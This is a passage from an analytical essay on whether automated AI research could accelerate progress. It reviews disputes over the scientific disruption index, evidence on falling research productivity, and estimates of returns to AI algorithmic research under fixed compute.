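Park and colleagues doubt that scientists have used up the easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar times. They attribute part of the decline to scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, citing more of their own papers and more of the same famous ones. But a flaw in the index would also produce similar declines in every field.

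They reported a similar decline in the language of titles. Between 1945 and 2010, the ratio of different words to total words fell by 76% to 88%, depending on the field. Milojević found the opposite trend in cognitive extent over much of the same period. The results probably differ because Milojević used samples of a fixed size, whereas that ratio falls whenever the amount of text grows. Much of the drop could therefore come from the growing number of papers.

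### Missing references and longer reference lists

The worked example can show how the index depends on record-keeping and citation habits. In every case in the table, eight later papers cite the work.

| References in the database | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A longer list | 5 | 3 | 32 | 0.05 |
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the paper has a longer reference list, one more of the papers that cite it also happens to cite one of its references, and 30 more papers cite only the references, so the index falls almost to zero. If the database has no references for the paper, the index takes its highest possible value, regardless of the paper's content.

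Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such empty records produced the decline. Because of a software bug, a chart of the scores by Park and colleagues omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1, though their averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared, and for patents it shrank substantially. They also looked up 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no references in SciSciNet, a free database, and found that 93 did have references in the original document. Since empty records became rarer over time, they concluded that the falling index reflected better record-keeping.

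Other databases have the same problem. *Dimensions* (2023) reports that the Dimensions database held 13 million publications without references, mainly because it had not received the necessary information. Such records can reverse the result of a test of the index. Review articles summarise existing work, so they should score lower than the papers they review. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), they did at first, but they scored higher once papers without references were removed.

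Longer reference lists separately bias the disruption index, and complete records would not fix this. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) reports simulations in which the index fell as lists grew and began to rise once journals capped their length. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found that the average score turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. The same pattern appeared when they shuffled citations at random, which removes any real disruption. They studied team size and did not test the decline over time, but reference lists have grown over the decades, so comparisons between periods have the same bias.

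### The reply and the state of the dispute

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline still appears under their critics' own methods. They left out every paper without references and still found that average disruptiveness in SciSciNet fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for empty records, to their own data, the disruptiveness index still fell by 0.082. That is nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

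Park and colleagues also criticised the SciSciNet data. About a fifth of the records they could check were editorials, book reviews and other items that rarely have references, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues added that some landmark papers really have no references, including the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement.

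The reply is good evidence that missing references do not explain the whole decline. But a fall of 0.082 is much smaller than the falls in the unadjusted averages, which were 0.36 for the physical sciences and 0.48 for the social sciences. The comparison with Nobel winners is also weak support, because it shows that the index differs little between prize-winning papers and ordinary ones.

Nature published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. The critique's title was milder than in 2024, when it called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The final title, listed by the critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), is "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". The university nevertheless announced in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* that almost the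 entire decline disappears after correction. The two sides also disagree about the Web of Science, which is not openly available. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says that his team reconstructed how Park and colleagues had used it and that the critique holds, while Funk argues that the team did this improperly.

Park, Leahey and Funk also helped to compile a list of 105 studies, most of which report a decline (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*). Many of these studies apply the same index to overlapping data, so their results are not independent. Studies that don't use citations are more useful. One found that the disruptive potential of US patents, judged by their text, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The list also includes exceptions, which are hard to explain if the decline is purely mechanical.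 One study found that AI papers became less disruptive until 2014 and then more disruptive as deep learning became the dominant approach, though another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for citation habits, but most of the original decline came earlier.

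Even a perfectly measured decline would matter only if the index captures disruption. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight versions of the index on five lists of papers that had won prizes or other honours. On average, the standard version ranked an honoured paper above a randomly chosen one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Huang and Xie's alternative did so 88% of the time, but a simple citation count did so 95% of the time. Prizes also go to papers that extend existing work, as Kohn and Sham's did, so this tests whether an index can find important papers more than whether it can find disruptive ones. The results still give little reason to read the falling index as a measure of how fast science is progressing.

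### Scarce attention or exhausted ideas

The cause of a slowdown matters more for automation than its exact size. Suppose the scientists in a field can read 1,000 new papers a year, and one paper in 100 contains an important idea. If the field publishes 2,000 papers and the scientists choose what to read at random, they find 10 of the 20 important ideas. If AI raises output to 20,000 papers of the same quality, they still find only 10 of the 200 important ideas. If they respond to the extra papers by relying on famous ones, as Chu and Evans expect, they find even fewer.

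In such a field, AI that writes papers would not speed up progress and might slow it down. AI that reads papers, checks them and picks out the promising ones could help scientists find all 200 ideas, 20 times as many as they find now, even if no one discovered anything new. That depends on AI choosing well, and scientists who use AI already seem to work on a narrower range of topics.

If the field is running out of ideas, better reading would help only until scientists had caught up on what they had overlooked. The field would then need a new source of discoveries, such as an instrument that allows new kinds of experiments.

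A steady number of highly disruptive papers fits both explanations. Scientists may be overlooking most of the important new ideas, or a growing workforce may be finding the same number each year because each is harder to find. The shift in individual authors' citations somewhat supports the first explanation, but authors might also return to famous papers because the new ones have less to offer. Research productivity has fallen in industry too, where companies can judge results without counting citations, so scarce attention is unlikely to be the only cause.

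AI could help settle the question by searching for valuable ideas in papers that scientists have ignored. If it found many that worked, scarce attention would be the better explanation for past slowdowns, and those slowdowns would be a weaker precedent for AI researchers that can read everything their colleagues write.

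## Why output per researcher falls, and which causes automation removes

In industry, economists can measure progress by what the research produced, such as a denser chip or a higher-yielding crop, instead of counting papers or citations. The best-known attempt to do this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020). Jones also introduced the idea equation.

### Steady growth from ever more researchers

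Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stays constant, a team of fixed size can keep the technology growing at a constant rate. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those men earn $100,000 on average, a company that spends $10 million on research counts as having 100 researchers, even if some of the money went to equipment.

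Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat that pace as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over that period, research effort at 41 makers of chips and chip-making equipment rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor is 8 if each firm's research spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 26 on a broader definition of chip research.

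Crops show a similar pattern. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. They found a similar rate of decline in medicine, where they measured progress by the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the 2017 version of the study, research productivity also fell in more than 85% of a sample of publicly listed firms, by around 10% a year on average. The data on firms are less reliable than the case studies, but they make it less likely that chips, crops and medicine are unusual.

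New technologies could still make up for old ones that are running out of improvements. To test this, Bloom and colleagues also looked at the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) had slowed by a factor of less than 2. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, mostly because of the extra effort.

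These results depend on measuring progress in percentages, a choice that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned when the 2017 version came out. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number added each year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each was adding more than 150,000 times as many transistors per year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is still the useful question for AI forecasts, because they mostly concern how long each doubling takes.

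### What the fall implies for acceleration

Progress can still accelerate while research productivity falls, as long as r is above 1, and the same data give a rough estimate of r. When a technology grows at a steady rate, L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

| Technology | Growth per year | Growth in research effort per year | r |
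|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | about 5 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4.5% to 8% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Technology across the economy | 1.25% | 4% | 0.3 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the figures for the whole economy. Chips are the most famous case of falling research productivity, but they also have by far the highest r. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress would have accelerated strongly.

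That does not make 5 a good guess for automated research, because doubling the number of transistors does not double the amount of research done. Chip makers also benefited from progress in other fields, such as materials science, which the calculation counts as the result of chip research. But the chip example shows that an 18-fold fall in research productivity is not enough to predict that AI research will level off. Crops and the wider economy are better evidence for levelling off, because their r is well below 1.

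### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. In the Asterisk essay's example, farmers are slow to buy better seeds, so yields stagnate even if plant breeders are as inventive as ever.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore split the process into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they matched to Census records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021. Because patents vary in quality, they also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

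On the first step, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher. Among publicly listed firms, however, patents per dollar ended lower than they began, which may help explain why some earlier studies found a decline. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% to 30%, so studies of large manufacturers missed a growing part of the country's inventions.

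Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to get 4.6% more. They then looked for a downward trend in patents across all firms that changes in research could not explain. They found a clear decline in only two of the 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample they tried, but one of those two was the most direct, which compared patents granted with research spending.

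The second step did not weaken either. From 1977 to 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. Growth from other sources weakened, and between 2007 and 2017 the factors common to all firms held sales down.

This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings because the two studies measure different things. A firm with 10 patents needs 10 more to double its stock, while a firm with 100 needs 100 more. Research can therefore produce more patents per dollar without making the stock grow any faster in percentage terms. Fort and colleagues estimate that patents contributed between 1 and 4 percentage points to sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, even though research spending nearly tripled. Sales growth from patents therefore fell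 per research dollar, much as Bloom and colleagues would expect.

Fort and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may arise because firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, and because innovation is so uncertain that research takes a long time to show results. They also report that the country's total stock of patents has been growing at a rising rate, which is hard to explain if ideas in general are running out.

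Patents leave out inventions that firms keep secret, so the ideas that matter most for growth could be getting harder to find without patent data showing it. For instance, an AI company may prefer to keep a better training method to itself. Firms also obtain some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. The Asterisk essay adds that an earlier version of the study found a fall in the average patent's value, measured by how its owner's share price reacted. That could mean inventions had become less useful or firms were finding it harder to profit from them.

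*The Rising Returns to R&D* supports the view that research has become more productive for individual firms. It uses Census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and reports that the returns to their research rose sharply, but also that rivals displaced their innovations more often. If part of a firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense, returns can rise for each firm while the industry as a whole gets less from its research.

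### Used-up ideas and costly experiments

The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Chips are good evidence for this because transistor counts measure technical progress directly and barely depend on marketing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so steeply because research effort grew so fast.

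The patent data also contain signs that individual fields run low on new ideas. Breakthrough patents surged with the personal computer and the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, then dropped, and had started to recover when the data ended. Fort and colleagues think that a new technology can bring a burst of ideas that levels off as the field matures. They cite a 2025 study of drugs, which found that chemists discovered new functional groups (the parts of a molecule that give it its properties) at a declining rate but made up for this by combining known groups in new ways.

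Both patterns fit the idea that research uses up the ideas within each field and that new fields supply more. A large number of AI researchers could find the harder ideas sooner, but would not by itself replace the ones used up. Some of them could look for new fields, though nobody knows how much effort finding one takes.

Researchers also need equipment. Fort and colleagues mention recent economic studies in which research staff and equipment depend on each other, so a shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find. This cause matters more for automated research than for most human research. If a company adds AI researchers faster than it adds chips for experiments, each researcher has less computing power to test ideas. Ideas could then look harder to find even if as many good ones remained as before.

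### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As Bloom and colleagues summarise it, he found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown. Both trends would be expected if people need longer to reach the frontier and then know a narrower part of it.

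Longer training alone cannot explain much of the fall. Suppose that researchers used to work from age 25 to 65 and now start at 30. They would lose an eighth of their careers, which is far smaller than an 18-fold fall in research productivity. The burden of knowledge could also lower productivity in other ways, since specialists in large teams spend time coordinating and may miss connections between fields. But Fort and colleagues point out that Jones linked age and team size to economic growth only through a model, so nobody has measured how much of the slowdown those two factors explain.

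Automation would remove most of this burden, since copies of a trained model need no training of their own. A single model can also cover many fields, which should make combining them easier. The copies would still have to learn what researchers had discovered since the model's training, though they could read far faster than people.

### Less able recruits

When a country expands research, it may have to hire people who are less good at it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the workforce tripled.

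They inferred ability from earnings because they could not observe it directly. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less as researchers than those who stayed, which suggests that those closest to leaving were less able than average. Pay among researchers had also become more unequal, as one would expect if people with a wider range of ability had joined. In their model, most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education, which brought less able students into the pool of potential researchers.

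The estimate relies on assumptions about how ability is distributed and assumes that earnings reflect it. Pay can become more unequal for many other reasons, and the surveys that followed people between jobs began only in the 1990s. But Ekerdt and Wu also cite more direct evidence from Denmark, where a 2002 policy expanded PhD places and the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially.

Lower ability would explain only part of the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 8, or three halvings, between the 1960s and the 2000s. A 49% fall in ability could account for about one of those halvings. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method allows for weaker recruits because it counts a lower-paid person as less than one researcher. But they measure pay against the average graduate's, so if graduates in general have become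 less able, as Ekerdt and Wu believe, the method misses that part of the decline. Bloom and colleagues recognise this problem and report similar results when they use GDP per person instead of graduate pay.

Ekerdt and Wu consider the fall in ability temporary, since it would stop once researchers' share of the workforce stopped rising. With a correction for it, standard models predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In the idea equation, that growth is proportional to r, so the same correction would raise the economy's r from about 0.3 to just under 0.6.

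The corrected value applies better to automated research, because the millionth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. Estimates of r from human fields are too low for AI to the extent that they reflect a shortage of talent. But even the corrected value for the economy is well below 1, so removing the talent shortage would not be enough to make progress accelerate.

### Duplicated effort

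Research productivity also falls if researchers repeat more of each other's work as their numbers grow, which a λ below 1 represents. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1. If it were one half, the 18-fold rise in chip research would amount to only a 4.2-fold rise in useful effort, and research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 4.2 instead of 18. Duplication could therefore explain much of the measured fall, but it could explain all of it only if λ were zero, meaning that extra researchers contributed nothing.

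Fort and colleagues' data offer some indirect evidence. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending tended to get only about 20% more patents. In the 2010s, it tended to get about 40% more. Extra research within a firm thus brought less than proportional returns in both periods, but the shortfall was smaller in the 2010s. These figures would miss some duplication between firms, such as two companies racing to make the same invention.

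Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when the amount of research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Automation could multiply the number of researchers within months, so historical estimates of λ may be too optimistic for the first years of automated research.

### Weak institutions and markets

Perhaps researchers are as productive as ever, and the decline comes from how institutions distribute money or how markets use the results. On institutions, Myers and Tham note that studies have documented many frictions in science, including researchers who fail to get resources for reasons that seem unrelated to their productivity. But they say economists have struggled to measure how much these frictions slow science down. Even large frictions would explain a long decline only if they had become worse over time.

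The Asterisk essay argues that an economy's productivity depends on how much of the market its most productive firms win. Suppose one firm makes 100 units per worker-hour and another makes 50. If the better firm has 60% of the workforce, the average is 80 units. If its share falls to 40%, the average falls to 70, although neither firm has become less productive. The essay cites a study by Decker and colleagues, which found that US firms' own productivity kept improving at the old rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the loss of dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders.

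The Economic Innovation Group, where Fort's co-author Goldschlag works, applies this argument to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. The paper argues that if a shortage of ideas did not hold back growth, even millions of AI geniuses might not produce a productivity boom. It suggests that growth may have slowed because ideas spread more slowly between firms, the number of workers grew more slowly, and large firms used regulation and political connections to hold off competitors.

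Weak markets may well explain part of the slowdown in the whole economy, but they don't explain chips well, because research productivity fell there even though the technology kept improving and manufacturers adopted it. Weak markets would also do little to slow research inside an AI company, because an engineer who finds a better way to train models can use it in the company's next model without waiting for customers or competitors to adopt it. They would have more effect on revenue, and so on how fast the company can buy chips.

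### What automation would do to each cause

The table applies to a company that has automated most of its AI research and includes the scarcity of attention that Chu and Evans describe in large scientific fields.

| Cause of falling output per researcher | Effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ideas used up | Outpaces it, if r is above 1 | More researchers can find harder ideas sooner, but they also use up the stock faster and do not refill it. |
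| Costly experiments | Leaves it, and may worsen it | Experiments still need chips and time, and more researchers have to share them. Better algorithms and experiment designs can ease the shortage. |
| Burden of knowledge | Mostly removes it | A company trains a model once and copies it, so new researchers need no years of study. |
| Less able recruits | Removes it | Every copy is as able as the original. |
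| Duplicated effort | Probably worsens it | Similar models tend to try similar ideas, and their number can grow very quickly. Shared records would reduce the repetition. |
| Scarce attention | Removes it, if AI judges well | AI can read every result, but it also has to recognise which ones are important. |
| Poor allocation of resources | Leaves part of it | The company can avoid slow grant applications, but someone still has to decide which experiments get computing power. |
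| Weak markets | Leaves it | The barriers arise after the discovery. They limit revenue and wider economic growth more than they limit the research itself. |

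## Does AI research show the same diminishing returns?

Past fields suggest a wide range of possible values of r for AI, since r was about 5 for chips and only 0.2 to 0.3 for crops. Researchers have tried to narrow the range by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. Some of their estimates are above 1 and some are below, and much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how far past progress depended on growing computing power.

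### Dividing one growth rate by another

Estimates of r for AI, like those for chips and crops, divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is about 1.58 doublings. If research effort also triples, r is 1, the threshold for acceleration. If effort only doubles, r is 1.58, and if it grows fivefold, r is 0.68.

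Cunningham and colleagues arrive at an r of 1 in this way and use it in a rough calibration against current models. They take the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. For research effort, they average the growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort tripled. However, the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022.

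The ratio also works only while progress is steady. In the idea equation, the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, itself changes at a percentage rate of

λ·g_L − β·g_A

where g_L is the growth rate of research effort. If g_A is constant, this expression is zero and the ratio g_A/g_L equals r. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is lower than r, and if progress is slowing down, the ratio is higher.

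Suppose that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year for a long time, and automation then makes effort grow tenfold a year. At first efficiency still only triples each year, so the ratio of its growth rate to that of effort drops to 0.48, although r is still 1. This may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing the recent growth rate of efficiency by that of effort could therefore make the returns to AI research look worse than they are.

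Cunningham and colleagues also count chips as part of research effort, which complicates the comparison in the opposite direction. If the stock of chips were fixed, automation would multiply the researchers but not the chips. An r of 1 on this measure would then be enough to sustain exponential growth only if extra researchers could fully make up for the missing computing power.

### Estimates for chess and other software

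Erdil and colleagues' best software data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They combined 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full idea equation instead gave an r of about 0.8. The fitted values of λ and β imply that Stockfish's growth rate was falling by about 17% a year, so growth was too unsteady for the simple ratio to work.

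For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. A single rate cannot determine r, so they started from a very wide range of possible values and worked out which best fitted the data.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
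| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The range for Stockfish comes from the standard error of its estimate. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers have little in common with modern AI.

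Computer vision is a closer match, but its estimate depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the simple ratio, which puts r at 1.45, implies that the number of authors nearly doubled every year. Erdil and colleagues point out that author counts for a new field start from a low base and can grow much faster than a broader count of the people whose work contributes to it. If research effort had really grown by only 50% a year, r would be about 2.3.

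They also warn that a count of authors leaves out the growing computing power available for experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, their figures are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. These estimates make acceleration more plausible for AI software than for crops or the economy as a whole, but are too uncertain to show that it is likely.

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson start from the same estimate for computer vision and add a very rough one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Eth and Davidson then allow for r to be up to twice as high because better training methods multiply the gains from other improvements, such as better tools around a model. They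 allow for another doubling because measures of efficiency do not capture new abilities.

This is how they reach their best guess of 1 to 4, which they then halve to allow for fixed chips. Nobody has measured either upward adjustment, so the top of the range depends largely on their judgment. Without the adjustments, the computer vision estimate would stay at 1.4, or 0.7 after halving. A forecaster who accepts their allowance for fixed chips but not their upward adjustments should therefore expect software progress to slow.

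### How fast AI algorithms improve

Estimates for language models begin with pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The r of 1 is based on this gain, which is roughly threefold per year. But the 95% range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. If research effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 based on this study alone.

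*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with a study of falling prices for open models, which also found a gain of about 3 times a year, and with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times. Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data.

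Estimates that include later stages of training tend to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 3.5 times a year and Anson Ho's estimate of 10 times a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least computing power any developer has used to reach a given level of capability.

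The table shows the r that each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year and progress were steady.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |
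| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The highest figures are a poor guide to automated research at the frontier, because developers who are catching up have advantages that a company trying to build the strongest model lacks. They already know that the goal is achievable, and may be able to copy published methods or train on text written by stronger models.

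Ho's estimate of 10 times a year is more relevant, because automated researchers would work on every stage of training. If it is right, and research effort tripled, r is about 2.1, which is well above the threshold in the simple model. But work on the later stages of training may have grown much faster than total staff numbers, in which case r would be lower.

The same problem arises with data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If companies got much of their efficiency gain by buying better data, their spending on data was part of their research effort. Few estimates of that spending exist. If it grew faster than staff and chips, including it would lower every value of r in the table.

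### Team sizes and reference lists

Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs of diminishing returns in AI publications. Harrison collected 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, published between 1983 and 2023, and 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations, mostly from the last decade of that period. The average number of authors per paper and the average number of references both rose in both groups, and rose faster in the arXiv papers.

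Earlier studies found similar trends in mathematics and economics. Harrison interprets them as signs that the burden of knowledge is growing in AI too.

Aaron Scher, a commenter on the post, objected that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that collaborating is an easy way to do so. Journals may also now expect longer reference lists. Scher suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of AI researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find if each paper contained as much progress as before. Harrison conceded that the original wording had been too strong, but still considered the trends weak evidence for a growing burden, partly because teams of inventors have also grown, which academic customs cannot explain.

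Scher's objection is a good one, because reference lists have grown longer in most of science, whatever the state of the field. The study also does not measure progress, so it cannot be used to estimate r. Even if Harrison's interpretation is right, the study should barely change a forecast for automated research, because automation would remove most of the burden.

### Gains that depend on scale

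A more serious problem for estimates of r is that algorithms and computing power improved together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace Ho and colleagues' total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They replaced the modern components of a small language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance.

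Most of the components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the gains partly overlapped, so a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one of the older design. Including published estimates for improvements not covered by these tests, such as better data, raised the total to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

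Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. Today's language models use a design called the Transformer, which replaced one called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. If the trend continued to the amounts of computing power developers used in 2023, the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

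They attribute a further 3.7-fold efficiency gain at that scale to a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Smaller inventions bring the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or almost 12 doublings. The Transformer and the better rule account for more than 10 of those doublings.

This makes it hard to say how much of the measured progress was discovery. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year and changes only the computing power, which it increases at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It would not grow compared with an earlier Transformer. If research effort tripled each year, the comparison with the LSTM would give an r of 0.44, even though the researchers had discovered nothing.

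On a fixed stock of chips, this kind of growth would stop. The remaining progress would be closer to what Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, a factor of 76 over 11 years. That is about 1.5 times a year, which gives an r of 0.37 if effort tripled each year. Even their total for large models is only 2.1 times a year, which gives an r of 0.68. Both figures make it less likely that software progress could accelerate without more chips.

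However, the result for large models is extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023. Few researchers have studied how best to enlarge LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer and the better rule still explained most of the total when they made the difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller. But their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length, which may have brought gains of a different kind.

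The study also gives a reason to doubt Eth and Davidson's reply that small experiments could replace large ones. In a small experiment, a new method may have only a modest advantage over the old one, as the Transformer did, or may even do worse. AI researchers limited to small experiments might then reject the ideas that would have helped most.

### Why past methods needed scale

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what scale-dependence could mean with an extreme case:

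C = min(A, T) · T

C is a model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms, and T is the computing power used to train it. If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. After that, even a millionfold improvement in algorithms has no effect until T increases. If AI development works this way, automated research could bring rapid gains for a while and then stall.

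But they also offer a different explanation for the past pattern. Companies expected to have far more computing power each year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale and little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount. If chips became the limit, priorities would change, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find ways to make better and better use of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent because they have less computing power.

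Some evidence supports this explanation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This improvement of about 2.5 times a year, at a level of performance that was modest by 2026, is well above the 1.5 times a year in Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results. But researchers may have borrowed some of the methods from work on much larger models, so the example does not show what they would have found without growing computing power.

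The explanation makes Gundlach and colleagues' result weaker evidence against forecasts of acceleration, but it does not justify returning to the higher estimates of r. Nobody knows how many good small-scale methods are left to find, or whether researchers would find them as quickly as they found the methods that relied on growing scale.

AI companies are still adding computing power very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. While that continues, gains that depend on scale should continue too, and estimates that assume a fixed stock of chips will understate overall progress. But Anthropic was already spending close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion a year, so the dependence on scale could seriously slow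 progress within a few years.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even if good methods for a fixed scale exist, researchers need computing power to find and test them. How much this slows automated research depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other from the mix of computing power and staff at AI companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. Companies should have shifted strongly towards computing power if the two are easily interchangeable, but kept the same mix if research needs them in fixed proportions. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which computing power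 per employee rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power.

The condition for acceleration on fixed chips depends on σ:

| σ | What extra researchers can do | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Make up for the missing computing power | r above 1 |
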